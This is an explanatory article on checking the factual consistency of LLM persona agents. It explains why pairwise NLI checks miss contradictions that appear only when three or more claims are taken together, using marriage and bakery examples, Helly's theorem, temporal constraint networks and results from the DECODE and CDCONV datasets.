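# Why pairwise checks miss contradictions in LLM persona dialogue, and how joint evaluation finds them

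## What does a persona consistency check look for?

A persona agent is a language model instructed or trained to speak as one particular person, real or invented. People chat with persona agents for fun and company, and researchers interview them in place of patients, students and survey respondents. In both cases, someone needs to know whether the agent stays the same person from one answer to the next, and a persona consistency check tests this. The checks discussed here concern facts rather than manner. They test whether the agent's statements about its life could all be true of one person.

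Often the answer is obvious. An agent that gives its birth year as 1983 and later as 1967 has failed. A harder case comes from Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, who put persona agents through long interviews. One agent made these three statements:

- It gave the full legal name of its spouse, as the marriage certificate has it. (Kim and colleagues blank out the name; call the spouse Robin.)
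- Robin died on 26 October 2004.
- The date on its marriage certificate is 27 June 2018.

The name and the death are consistent because the speaker could have married Robin and been widowed in 2004. The name and the wedding date are also consistent, since from those two statements alone, the speaker married Robin in June 2018 and Robin could still be alive. The death and the wedding date are consistent because, without the statement about the name, nothing connects Robin to the marriage. Robin could be a brother or an old friend who died in 2004, and the speaker could have married someone else in 2018.

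The three statements don't fit together. Robin is the spouse on the certificate, the certificate dates from 2018, and by then Robin had been dead for more than thirteen years. Strictly, the statements contradict each other only if nobody marries a dead person, which the agent never said. A background assumption is an unstated fact about the world, like this one, that a contradiction relies on.

This assumption has a real exception. *Mariage à titre posthume* (Armand, 2025), a French deputy's written question to the justice minister, describes how article 171 of the Civil Code lets a living person marry a dead partner if the President authorises it, there is proof that the partner had consented, and there are serious grounds. The answers could also be consistent for more ordinary reasons. The Robin who died may be a namesake of the Robin on the certificate. Or the speaker may have married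 Robin in the 1990s, been widowed, remarried in 2018, and answered one question from each marriage certificate. That last reading requires only some loose wording, and a good interviewer would ask about it. Most listeners would still conclude that no such person exists, and they would probably be right, but their conclusion depends on whether their assumptions hold.

### Characters and stand-ins

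What a contradiction costs depends on what the agent is for. In role-play, the agent plays a character for a user. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Persona to Personalization*, a survey of the field, describe developers building such characters from biographies, novels and films, mainly for entertainment and emotional engagement. In simulation, the agent stands in for a human being whom a researcher or trainer would otherwise have to recruit. The prompt may then be as thin as an instruction to be a mathematician, or it may run to a full life history. (*Persona* has a further use, which *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) calls personalisation: an assistant adapts to its user. Such an assistant need not have any life story to check.)

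A contradiction in role-play breaks the story, and the user may leave. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,374 Reddit discussions about Character.AI, a service for chatting with user-made characters, and found that users expected a character to remember its own persona. One user was enjoying a chat with a character called Levi but closed it as soon as Levi announced that he was the "beast titan", which contradicted the original story. People who post on Reddit are not a random sample of users, so this shows that contradictions drive people away but not how often. Contradictions do seem to be common in interactive fiction. In the tests that *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes, the most frequent failure was a narrator contradicting facts the story had already established.

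A contradiction makes a simulation unreliable as evidence about people, because no real person could match the persona. Kim and colleagues give the example of a simulated patient who denies any drug allergy and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin. A trainee doctor who practises on that patient learns nothing useful about taking a history. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who become cheerful, as if cured, after a turn or two of conversation.

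There is some evidence that simulated respondents are useful in aggregate. *PersonaEval* (2026) cites replications in which language models recovered 73–81% of the main effects from human experiments, although with inflated effect sizes and weaker results on sensitive topics. But these replications don't show whether any single persona is coherent, because an average can be right even when the individual respondents are not. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), most research on simulated people treats a single trial as the result and doesn't test whether the behaviour lasts through a longer exchange.

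Role-play and simulation also differ in which background assumptions a check may use. Robin's marriage is impossible for a survey respondent in Ohio but unremarkable in a vampire novel. Kim and colleagues exclude fictional characters from their test because they consider them shaped by an author's intentions rather than by social reality. Anyone checking a fictional character must first find out what is possible in that character's world.

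### Claims, pairs and whole sets

A claim is one checkable thing the persona has said about itself or its life. A reply may contain several claims or, like "I'd rather not say", none. A contradiction is a set of claims that cannot all be true under the evaluator's background assumptions.

This definition is narrower than some researchers' usage. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) also counts two utterances as contradictory when the same persona would be unlikely to say both, such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. Kim and colleagues exclude preferences and personality, since real people are often extroverts who prefer to stay at home. The narrow definition is better here because evaluators can determine whether a set of claims can be true together, at least once the assumptions are stated, while judging what is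 "unlikely for this sort of person" invites them to rely on stereotypes.

A pairwise check compares two texts at a time, such as two claims, or the persona's written profile and one reply. A profile may hold twenty facts, so comparing it with a reply can cover a lot, but this omits everything the agent has made up since the conversation began. A joint check tests whether a whole set of claims can be true together. A joint contradiction, such as the one about Robin's marriage, is a set of three or more claims that cannot all be true, although any two of them can be true together.

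Such cases also occur outside interviews. A Character.AI user in the study by Ma and colleagues complained about a character who is 5'3" yet "towers over" the user, who is 5'5". The contradiction appears only when the two heights and the towering are considered together, because any two of these details could both be true. The user had also specified that the character was the shorter of the two, so a pairwise check could have found that this conflicted with "towers over". If the user had given only the heights, a pairwise check would have missed the contradiction.

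Checking more pairs does not help. Song, Son and Lee (2025) note in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* that a set of N statements has N(N−1)/2 pairs, or 1,225 for fifty claims. An evaluator could judge all 1,225 correctly and still miss the contradiction about Robin's spouse. Checking every group of three would take 19,600 comparisons and would still miss contradictions that appear only when four claims are combined.

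The order of conversation makes the check easier. When a set of claims cannot all be true, the agent makes one of them last, after all the others are in the transcript. An evaluator that tests each new claim against all the earlier ones combined therefore has the complete conflicting set at that turn. For Robin, this happens at the wedding date. A pairwise check at the same turn would compare the date with the name, then the date with the death, and find no conflict either time. If the answers came in another order, the conflict would appear at whichever of the three came last.

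In Kim and colleagues' check, a reply at turn t fails if it contradicts the earlier replies taken together. They also instruct the judge to flag only conflicts that the current reply triggers and to ignore those between earlier turns. Some such rule is necessary because once a transcript contains a contradiction, no later claim can be true together with all of it. A strictly literal check would then fail every remaining turn, even an unrelated reply such as "I have a dog."

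A judge that sees the whole set of claims can catch a joint contradiction, but it may still miss it. A verdict of "conflict" alone also doesn't identify which earlier claims caused the contradiction.

### Labels, judges and scores

Many pairwise checks rest on natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling how two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the label as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the negation of the hypothesis follows, and neutral otherwise. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave plainer instructions to the crowdworkers who wrote their 570,152 sentence pairs. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false.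 For a caption about two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is entailment, and a caption that puts the pets on a couch is a contradiction.

A perfect NLI system that compared the three statements about Robin two at a time would correctly label all three pairs neutral. A more accurate classifier will not fix the problem, because the check considers only two statements at a time.

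NLI labels also depend on whether two texts concern the same thing. Bowman and colleagues use the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic, which is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking and neutral if they describe two. Always assuming a single event doesn't work, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about somebody's lunch. They instead tied both sentences to one photo. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) gives raters a fourth label, "ambiguous reference", for pairs whose label depends on who or what the words refer to. In persona dialogue, it is normally clear who "I" refers to, but "Robin" and "my marriage certificate" can be ambiguous, as the namesake and the second wedding showed.

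A judge is a language model that an evaluator asks to decide whether statements are consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues write it as a function J(x, y), where x is a reference text and y is the reply under test. Its value is 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if they are not. A judge can read much more than a sentence at a time, so the check is pairwise if x is a single earlier reply and joint if x is the whole transcript up to that point. Readers who know only that a method "uses an LLM judge" therefore know very little about whether it could catch Robin's contradiction.

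Evaluators score a check by comparing its verdicts with a list of the real contradictions. Precision is the share of flagged contradictions that are real, and recall is the share of real contradictions that the check flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P+R), which is closer to the lower of the two. Kim and colleagues compared models on a related task, extracting checkable names and claims from interview transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.51, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.78 and 0.56. Both have an F1 of 0.65, although Claude makes far fewer false extractions and Gemini misses somewhat less.

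A pairwise check misses every joint contradiction, which limits its recall. If a transcript contains ten contradictions and three of them are joint, a flawless pairwise check has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.82. Real checks also raise false alarms, which lower precision. Song and colleagues point out that testing more pairs makes at least one false alarm more likely. Fifty consistent claims form 1,225 pairs, so an error rate of 1% per pair would produce about twelve false alarms.

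People have to write the list of real contradictions, and people disagree. Raw agreement between raters is a flattering measure, because two raters who label almost everything "consistent" will agree most of the time without reading very carefully. Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement one would expect from luck: if the raters agree on a share A of the items and chance alone would give C, the corrected score is (A − C)/(1 − C), where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for several raters. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, human raters judging the consistency of dialogue agreed 72.91% of the time, which sounds respectable, but the average Fleiss' kappa was only 0.303. (The running text of the same paper gives 69.16% and 0.063, which is worse.)

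Kappa can be low despite high agreement when contradictions are rare. Suppose two raters each flag five of 100 replies, and two of the flagged replies are the same. They agree on 94 replies, but about 90 agreements would be expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.37. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently to handle imbalanced labels, gives 0.93 for the same data. Kim and colleagues used AC1 and report 0.885 among five human annotators, and 0.829 between those annotators and their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. These values aren't directly comparable with the 0.303, so they don't show that the second group of raters was more careful. A high AC1 also doesn't establish that a judge finds contradictions. In the example above, a judge that never flagged anything would score about 0.95 against either rater, with a recall of zero.

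## How can claims that agree in pairs be impossible together?

A set of claims is jointly satisfiable if, under the evaluator's background assumptions, all of them are true in at least one possible life. Two claims are consistent if some possible life fits both. Three claims can be consistent in every pair but impossible together, as the claims about Robin's marriage are. This happens when each pair fits some possible life, but the remaining claim is false in every life that fits the pair.

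A minimal conflict is a set of claims that cannot all be true, but removing any one claim makes the rest possible together. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) calls this a minimal unsatisfiable subset and requires every smaller subset of it to be possible. The two definitions are equivalent because removing claims never makes a possible set impossible. Every impossible set contains at least one minimal conflict, which can be found by going through the claims in turn and discarding each one whose removal leaves the rest impossible. If the agent with the spouse called Robin also mentions having a dog, the four claims cannot all be true, but the claim about the dog is not part of the minimal conflict.

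The number of claims in a minimal conflict determines which checks can find it. An evaluator who correctly tests every group of up to k claims (k is two for a pairwise check) will detect that a transcript is inconsistent exactly when it contains a minimal conflict of k claims or fewer.

### Four claims about a bakery

Suppose a persona agent makes these claims at different points in an interview:

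- "I was born in 1980."
- "I was thirty when I started at the bakery."
- "I worked there fifteen years."
- "I left in 2019."

Someone born in 1980 turns thirty in 2010, and fifteen years after that it is 2025. So the four claims cannot all be true. Any three of them can, though, and for each claim left out there is a perfectly ordinary life that fits the others:

| Claim left out | Born | Started | Left |
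|---|---|---|---|
| Left in 2019 | 1980 | 2010, aged 30 | 2025, after 15 years |
| Worked fifteen years | 1980 | 2010, aged 30 | 2019, after 9 years |
| Thirty at the start | 1980 | 2004, aged 24 | 2019, after 15 years |
| Born in 1980 | 1974 | 2004, aged 30 | 2019, after 15 years |

These lives also show that each of the six pairs is consistent. The person who left in 2025 fits the birth year, the starting age and the fifteen years, which covers three pairs. The other three pairs all include the leaving date. The person who started at 24 fits the leaving date with the birth year and with the fifteen years, and the person who stayed nine years fits it with the starting age. A check of every pair would therefore pass this transcript, and so would a check of every triple.

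Loose wording doesn't reconcile the claims. If the agent was born on the first day of 1980, started on its thirtieth birthday and rounded fourteen and a half years up to fifteen, it left in the middle of 2024, four and a half years after the end of 2019. A second period of work at the bakery would reconcile them. Someone who started in 2010, left in 2019, came back a year later and stayed for another six years has worked there for fifteen years and did leave in 2019. The contradiction depends on assuming that the agent worked there without a break.

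The date of the interview matters as well. If the agent said all this in 2023, then the birth year, the starting age and the fifteen years are impossible together even without the leaving date, because they put the end of the job in 2025 and the agent spoke of the job as over. The minimal conflict then has three claims. Its size depends on what the evaluator takes for granted, in this case the interview date.

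### Either/or claims, cycles and too few options

The contradiction in the bakery story depends on arithmetic, but other joint contradictions don't. Song and colleagues give the example of a train that arrives at either eight or nine, does not arrive at eight, and does not arrive at nine. Similarly, a persona agent might say that it learned Portuguese from either its grandmother or its first husband. Later it says that its grandmother never taught it any Portuguese, and later still that its first husband didn't either. Any two of these claims can be true together. If the either/or claim and one denial are true, the agent learned from the other person. If both denials are true, it could have learned in evening classes. All three can't be true, because the denials rule out both of the teachers that the first claim allows.

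Longer lists of options produce larger conflicts. If the agent names k possible teachers and then denies each of them, the minimal conflict has k + 1 claims, because all the denials can be true without the either/or claim, and removing any one denial leaves that teacher possible. An interviewer could easily produce such a case by asking about each option in a separate question.

Comparisons can also run in a circle. An agent says that Ana is older than Ben, that Ben is older than Carla, and that Carla is older than Ana. Any two of these claims put the three siblings in a definite order, but all three together would make Ana older than herself. In a circle of ten relatives, the contradiction appears only when all ten comparisons are considered together, because dropping any one leaves a consistent order from oldest to youngest.

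A third cause of these contradictions is having too few options. Suppose the bakery had only an early and a late shift, and Dana, Eli and Farah each worked one of them last Saturday. The agent says that Dana and Eli worked different shifts, that Eli and Farah did, and that Farah and Dana did. By the first two claims, Dana and Farah both worked the shift Eli didn't, which contradicts the third. Any two of the claims can be true together, because the person named in both can work one shift while the other two people work the other.

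The evaluator may know that the bakery had two shifts, or the agent may have said so. If the agent said so, the statement counts as a claim and the minimal conflict has four members, because with a third shift everyone could have worked separately.

### The general result

He et al. prove a theorem based on this shortage of options. For any number N of three or more, there is a set of N(N−1)/2 claims that is impossible as a whole even though every pair in it is consistent. Their proof uses graph colouring, but the same argument works with shifts.

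Suppose N colleagues each work exactly one shift on a day with N − 1 shifts, where N is at least three. For every two colleagues, there is a claim that they worked different shifts, which makes N(N−1)/2 claims. Any two of these claims can be true together, even if only two shifts are used. If the claims concern four different people, one person from each claim can work the early shift and the other two can work the late shift. If the claims have a person in common, that person can work the early shift and the other two can work the late shift. But the claims can't all be true, because N people would then be on N different shifts, and there are only N − 1.

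The construction also shows that the whole set is a minimal conflict, because removing any one claim makes the rest consistent. Without the claim about Dana and Eli, for example, those two can share a shift, everyone else can have a shift alone, and N − 1 shifts suffice. With ten colleagues and nine shifts, the set has 45 claims, and any 44 of them could be true together. A check that only tests groups up to a fixed size, whether two, three or forty, will therefore miss contradictions in some possible transcripts.

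This proves that such transcripts exist but doesn't show that they occur in practice. People rarely make 45 separate claims about which pairs never shared a shift. They say "none of us ever shared a shift", a single claim that conflicts with "ten of us worked the nine shifts that day". Conflicts among three or four claims matter more in practice because they are easy to produce.

### When one claim can flip the verdict

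He and colleagues also describe a chain of claims whose consistency depends on every link. For example, the agent at the two-shift bakery might say that it swapped shifts in February, kept the same shift in March, swapped in April, swapped again in May and kept the same shift in June. It might then add that it worked the same shift in June as in January. Three swaps would have put it on the opposite shift, so the six claims cannot all be true.

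The story would work if one of the three swaps had been a month of staying put, leaving two swaps, or if one of the two months of staying put had been a swap, making four. Only the parity of the number of swaps (whether it is odd or even) matters.

In symbols, let zᵢ be 0 for the early shift in month i and 1 for the late shift, and let xᵢ be 1 if the agent swapped before the following month and 0 if it did not. Each link in the chain is the claim zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ ⊕ xᵢ, where ⊕ is addition with the rule that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Following N links gives

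zₙ₊₁ = z₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ, with n = N.

The closing claim, that the last shift was the same as the first, therefore holds exactly when x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ = 0. Otherwise, the minimal conflict consists of all N + 1 claims. An evaluator who overlooked one month could not tell whether the story was consistent.

The chain gives He and colleagues a reason to doubt that a judge can reliably assess a long list of claims at once. They cite *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024), which studies how transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, handle functions like parity. The paper measures a function's sensitivity by counting how many single-bit changes to an input would change the output, averaged over all inputs. Sensitivity is n for the parity of n bits, the highest possible, but grows only like the square root of n for a majority vote. Hahn and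 Rofin prove that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, tiny changes to its parameters must substantially alter its answers. They argue that this is why training so rarely finds parameters that compute such functions.

The difficulty arises when the network answers without intermediate steps. Hahn and Rofin note that the brittleness disappears when a transformer can use a scratchpad. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error of a transformer that has learned parity. The bound grows linearly with input length if the network writes out its steps and exponentially if it does not. An exponential upper bound doesn't prove that learning fails, but the contrast fits Hahn and Rofin's result. However, He and colleagues warn against reading Hahn and Rofin's theorem as a direct limit on the models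 that people use as judges.

The parity chain is a better argument against snap verdicts than against joint checks, because a judge that writes "January early, February late, March late" and so on only has to take one easy step at a time. Real life stories are also much less sensitive to a single change than parity is. Changing the name of a persona's dog will hardly ever affect whether the rest of the story holds together.

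### When pairs are enough

A pairwise check misses no contradictions in a large class of claims, those that each restrict one quantity to a single value or an unbroken interval. Examples are "I was born in 1980", "I was born after 1975" and "I have two or three children". If a set of such claims is inconsistent, at least two of them contradict each other. Among the claims about year of birth, for instance, one has the latest start and one has the earliest end. If these two are consistent, every year from that start to that end satisfies all the claims, so if the claims are inconsistent, these two must contradict each other.

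The same holds when a claim restricts several quantities separately, as in "I'm in my forties and have two or three children." Geometrically, such a claim is a box with sides parallel to the axes. *Helly's Theorem*, a survey by Amenta, De Loera and Soberón (2015), gives the general result that if every two of a finite set of such boxes overlap, they all have a point in common. Pairwise checks should therefore do well on profile facts such as age, home town and number of children, as long as the agent states each one outright.

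The bakery story is different because two of its claims link quantities. "I was thirty when I started" fixes the gap between the year of birth and the starting year without restricting either year alone. Helly's theorem, which Eduard Helly stated in 1913 and published in 1923, is the relevant result for such claims. It concerns convex sets, which contain the whole straight line segment between any two of their points. The claim about fifteen years is convex. Working from 2004 to 2019 and working from 2010 to 2025 both satisfy it, and so does everything in between, such as working from 2007 to 2022.

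According to Helly's theorem, if every n + 1 of a finite number of convex sets in n-dimensional space have a common point, then all of the sets have a common point. A minimal conflict among convex claims about n quantities therefore has at most n + 1 members. If it had more, every n + 1 of its claims would be possible together, because any smaller part of a minimal conflict is possible. By the theorem, all of its claims would then be possible together, so there would be no conflict.

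Grinberg (2026), in *Helly's Theorem*, a note for teachers, proves the case of equations in three unknowns, where each equation is a plane in three-dimensional space. If every four planes share a point and the planes are not all identical, two different ones meet in a line. Either every other plane contains that line, so all the equations have a common solution, or some third plane cuts the line at a single point. Those three planes share only that point, so every other plane must pass through it too, and it solves all the equations. For a persona, the first claim leaves a plane of possibilities for its life, the second leaves a line, the third leaves a point, and a fourth can rule out that point.

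The bakery story has three unknowns, the years of birth, starting and leaving, and it reaches the limit of four claims. It has the same structure as Grinberg's example, the equations x = 0, y = 0, z = 0 and x + y + z = 1, any three of which have a solution. To see this, let x be the year of birth minus 1980, y the starting age minus 30, and z the length of the job in years minus 15. The first three claims become x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0, and leaving in 2019 becomes x + y + z = −6. In both examples, the four equations describe planes that form the faces of a tetrahedron. Three faces meet at each corner, but no point lies on all four. The corners of the bakery's tetrahedron are the four lives in the table above.

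For claims about dates, there is a more direct way to see this. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, treat each date as a point and each claim as a limit on the gap between two points, with the start of the calendar as an extra point. In the bakery story, four of these limits form a loop:

- The agent left at most 2,019 years after the start of the calendar.
- It started at most −15 years after leaving, which means at least fifteen years before.
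- It was born at most −30 years after starting.
- The calendar started at most −1,980 years after the birth.

A loop ends where it starts, so the gaps around it must add up to zero. But the limits add up to 2,019 − 15 − 30 − 1,980 = −6, the six years by which the story fails. Dechter and colleagues show that such claims are consistent exactly when no loop of limits adds up to less than zero. The limits in the circle of siblings also add up to less than zero, because each "older than" puts one birth at least a little before another.

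Helly's bound also follows from the loops. If a loop with a negative total visits a date twice, it splits into two shorter loops, at least one of which has a negative total. The shortest loop with a negative total therefore visits no date twice. Since it can visit only the n unknown dates and the start of the calendar, it has at most n + 1 links.

The bound is less useful for a whole interview than for a single episode. A transcript may mention forty dates, and the theorem then allows a minimal conflict of 41 claims. But such a conflict would need a chain of forty linked dates, each fixed only relative to the last. People telling stories usually give a calendar year every few steps, and each of those years can expose a contradiction within a shorter part of the chain.

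Suppose an agent says that it has five siblings and as many brothers as sisters. These claims contradict each other because they would require two and a half of each, and siblings come only in whole numbers. Requiring whole numbers can also increase how many claims must be checked together to find a contradiction. *Transversal Numbers over Subsets of Linear Spaces* (Averkov and Weismantel, 2010) gives the maximum for linear inequalities in n unknowns, which is n + 1 when the unknowns can take any value and 2ⁿ when all must be whole numbers. For three unknowns this is eight rather than four, and for ten it is 1,024 rather than eleven. These are worst cases, and the sibling contradiction involves only two claims.

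### Claims that escape the bound

Either/or claims can produce larger conflicts because they are not convex. Suppose an agent says it was born in the year of either the Montreal or the Moscow Olympics, so in 1976 or 1980. It also says that it was born after 1976, and later that it was born before 1980. All three claims cannot be true, but any two can. The Olympics claim fits with a birth after 1976 if the year was 1980, and with a birth before 1980 if the year was 1976. The other two claims are both true if the year was 1978. With one unknown, Helly's theorem guarantees that conflicting convex claims include a pair that conflicts. It does not apply here because the either/or claim permits 1976 and 1980 but nothing between them.

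"Different from" claims also have a gap. If Dana and Eli worked different shifts, Dana's was earlier or later than Eli's but not the same. Suppose a day has three shifts, and every two of four colleagues are claimed to have worked different ones. The six claims, one for each pair, can't all be true, but any five can. They form a minimal conflict of six claims with only four unknowns, whereas convex claims with four unknowns would need at most five.

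Inconsistencies are also harder to find when claims allow two or more separate intervals. If each claim allows only one, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds any inconsistency in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of dates. With two or more, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Dechter and colleagues prove this by translating graph colouring into claims about time, much as the shift example above translates it into claims about shifts.

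Their straightforward solution is to try each combination of options in turn. In their example, John commutes by car or by bus and Fred drives or takes a carpool, which makes four combinations. Three are possible given when each of them left or arrived. The fourth, in which John takes the bus and Fred takes the carpool, is impossible because the bus would get John to work at least twenty minutes too late. A persona transcript with ten two-way choices would give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check quickly, so the problem's hardness matters more in theory than for an interview of ordinary length.

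### How many groups there are to check

Suppose an evaluator decides that conflicts of up to four claims are the ones worth catching and sets out to test every group of that size. The numbers grow quickly:

| Claims in the transcript | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 27,405 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 230,300 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |

If the bakery story is the only contradiction in a transcript of fifty claims, exactly one of the 230,300 possible groups of four claims contains it. Grinberg suggests that students think of testing small groups of equations as sampling. Helly's theorem guarantees that an inconsistency will appear in some group of the right size, but a random sample of a thousand groups of four would include the right one less than half a percent of the time.

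Splitting the transcript doesn't solve the problem either. He and colleagues point out that when one divides an inconsistent set in two, the conflict may lie in one part, in the other, or across both, and in the last case each part looks consistent. If the bakery story's four claims are scattered at random among fifty and an evaluator reads the transcript in two halves of 25, all four land in the same half only about 11% of the time, compared with about 49% for two conflicting claims. An evaluator who feeds a long interview to a judge in sections is therefore much more likely to miss joint contradictions than direct ones.

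### Wording and derived claims

The number of claims needed to form a contradiction depends partly on how the agent phrases them. If the agent that Kim and colleagues interviewed had said "my spouse died on 26 October 2004" instead of using the spouse's name, that reply and the wedding date would have contradicted each other, assuming there was only one marriage. A pairwise check can therefore catch an impossible marriage in one agent's replies but miss the same marriage in another's because the second agent used a name.

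Background knowledge can likewise reduce the number of sentences needed for a contradiction. One of Song and colleagues' inconsistent sets has three sentences: if a couple walks hand in hand, a couple is walking together; no couple is walking together; and either a couple walks hand in hand or a couple is walking together. Treated as bare formulas, all three are needed for the contradiction. But the conditional is true because of what the words mean, so anyone who understands English can see that the other two contradict each other without it. A pairwise check that accounts for word meanings might catch this contradiction, so test sets built from logical templates may contain fewer genuine joint contradictions than their formulas suggest.

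Whether a pairwise check can find a contradiction also depends on how the evaluator divides the transcript. An agent might say in one reply that it was born in 1980, started at the bakery at thirty and stayed for fifteen years, and in another that it left in 2019. A pairwise check that compares whole replies can find this contradiction. If the evaluator first splits the replies into single claims, as many fact-checking methods do, every pair is consistent and the contradiction appears only when all four claims are checked together. A count of joint contradictions therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the evaluator compared replies or single claims.

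An evaluator can also reduce the number of claims in a conflict by inferring new claims from what the agent said. The birth year and starting age imply that the agent started in about 2010, and adding fifteen years gives a departure in about 2025. This derived claim directly contradicts "I left in 2019", so two small inferences reduce a conflict among four claims to a conflict between two.

This always works for dates with single intervals. The shortest-path algorithm that Dechter and colleagues use takes the dates three at a time and derives the tightest limit that two known gaps place on the third gap. If the story is impossible, some date eventually has to come before itself. If the story is possible, the derived limits let one choose the dates in any order, checking each new date only against those already chosen, and there will always be a valid date to choose.

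The guarantee does not hold with several intervals. Dechter and colleagues give the example of four points that must all take different values when only three values are available, as when four colleagues need separate shifts and there are only three. Any three of the colleagues can have separate shifts, so a procedure that checks three at a time derives nothing new and stops without detecting that the fourth has no shift left.

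Careless derivation also creates false contradictions. Someone born in 1980 is still thirty for most of 2011 if their birthday falls late in the year. An evaluator who derives "started in 2010" from "started at thirty" will report a conflict on reading "I started in 2011", even though the story is consistent. The evaluator has to derive "started in 2010 or 2011" instead, and carry that uncertainty into every later derivation. The evaluator also needs to record where each derived claim came from. The agent never said that it left in 2025, so if that date is impossible, the mistake could be in the birth year, the starting age or the fifteen years.

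## What do the usual persona metrics compare?

Pairwise checks became standard through a simplifying assumption that Welleck and colleagues stated openly in 2018. They define a persona contradiction as an utterance that contradicts a subset of the persona's profile, and a subset can contain any number of sentences. By this definition, an agent whose profile contains the first three claims of the bakery story contradicts its persona by saying that it left in 2019. But they then recast the problem as natural language inference, which takes two texts at a time. To do so, they assume that every contradiction is between two sentences and set aside any relationship that needs more than two.

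The assumption let them use rules to generate training data. They started from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. Crowdworkers reduced each of its 10,832 profile sentences to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog). Two sentences with the same triple are labeled as entailment. Changing the relation, the object or a number gives a contradiction, so "i have a brother and 3 sisters" contradicts a sentence that mentions four sisters. The training set has 310,110 sentence pairs.

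A classifier trained on these pairs labelled 89.96% of a human-verified test set correctly, compared with 47.03% for the same classifier trained on Bowman and colleagues' photo captions. When Welleck and colleagues used a similar classifier to demote a chatbot's contradictory candidate replies, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the profile fell from 32.5% to 8.96% on a test about what the persona has.

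A third classifier, which received the triples instead of the sentences, reached 99.69%. Two triples are therefore enough to predict almost every label in the dataset, and no example depends on a third fact. Checking only pairs loses little for profiles like these, because a claim such as "I have three sisters" fixes one quantity outright. Pairwise checks can miss contradictions when a persona's facts are linked, as the bakery worker's are.

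### Pair by pair or all at once

The best early evidence for comparing pairs comes from *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a dataset called DECODE. The task is to decide whether the last utterance of a dialogue contradicts anything said before it and, preferably, to identify which earlier utterances it contradicts. This definition allows a contradiction to involve more than two utterances.

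Crowdworkers wrote 17,713 dialogues by continuing existing conversations so that the final utterance contradicted something the speaker had said earlier. Nie and colleagues added an equal number of dialogues without contradictions. A separate test set has 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end with the bot contradicting itself.

Nie and colleagues then trained two versions of RoBERTa, a language model that researchers commonly adapt for classification. One read the whole dialogue as a single text. The other compared the last utterance with each earlier utterance by the same speaker, one at a time, and took the highest contradiction probability as its answer. The table gives the accuracy of both, including on two altered versions of the human-written test:

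| Test set | Pair by pair | Whole dialogue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human-written dialogues | 93.19% | 96.85% |
| Same, with two random turns inserted | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| Same, with the contradicted turns removed | 78.4% | 34.4% |
| Conversations with chatbots | 84.69% | 70.03% |

The whole-dialogue classifier came out ahead on dialogues like those in its training data but far behind on chatbot conversations, apparently because it had learned to recognise how crowdworkers write when asked to contradict themselves. After Nie and colleagues removed the turns that the last utterance contradicted, it still reported a contradiction about two thirds of the time (third row).

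Giving the whole-dialogue classifier only the last speaker's utterances raised its accuracy on chatbot conversations to just 73.17%, so the other speaker's words were not the main problem. Adding several other inference datasets to the training data helped more, raising its accuracy to 77.09%. The pairwise classifier reached 83.64% with the same training data, so the gap between them fell from about fifteen points to under seven.

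This was a good reason to compare pairs in 2021. Limiting the classifier to two utterances at a time made a shortcut harder to learn, and that benefit could easily outweigh missing a few joint contradictions. But the experiment doesn't show that contradictions always lie in pairs. It is also weak evidence about a modern judge, which can read a transcript without any training on DECODE and so has had no chance to learn that shortcut.

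The pairwise classifier was also not very precise in ordinary use. In the unselected chatbot conversations, only 381 of 8,933 utterances were contradictions. The classifier found 74.28% of them, but its precision was 23.94%, so roughly three of every four utterances it flagged were not contradictions. Its average score for each chatbot still had a correlation of 0.81 with how often people caught that chatbot in a contradiction, so a noisy check can rank chatbots tolerably well even if it is unreliable on individual replies.

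### Replies need their questions

A reply's meaning often depends on the question it answers. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that says "I love to eat rice!" and then "I dislike!" The replies look contradictory, but the second question was whether the bot disliked noodles. A question can also reveal a contradiction. If a bot answers "Dogs, cats" and later says that it dislikes cats, the two replies contradict each other only because the first question asked which animals it liked.

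Zheng and colleagues' dataset has 11,660 Chinese conversations, each with two user turns (mostly questions) and two chatbot replies. A RoBERTa classifier that saw only the replies was right 75.7% of the time. Adding the user's turns raised this to 78.6%, and a version that checked for different kinds of contradiction in sequence reached 80.4%. Context helped here but hurt in DECODE's chatbot test. However, the training and test conversations came from the same collection, so the classifiers weren't tested on different material, which is what exposed the shortcut in DECODE.

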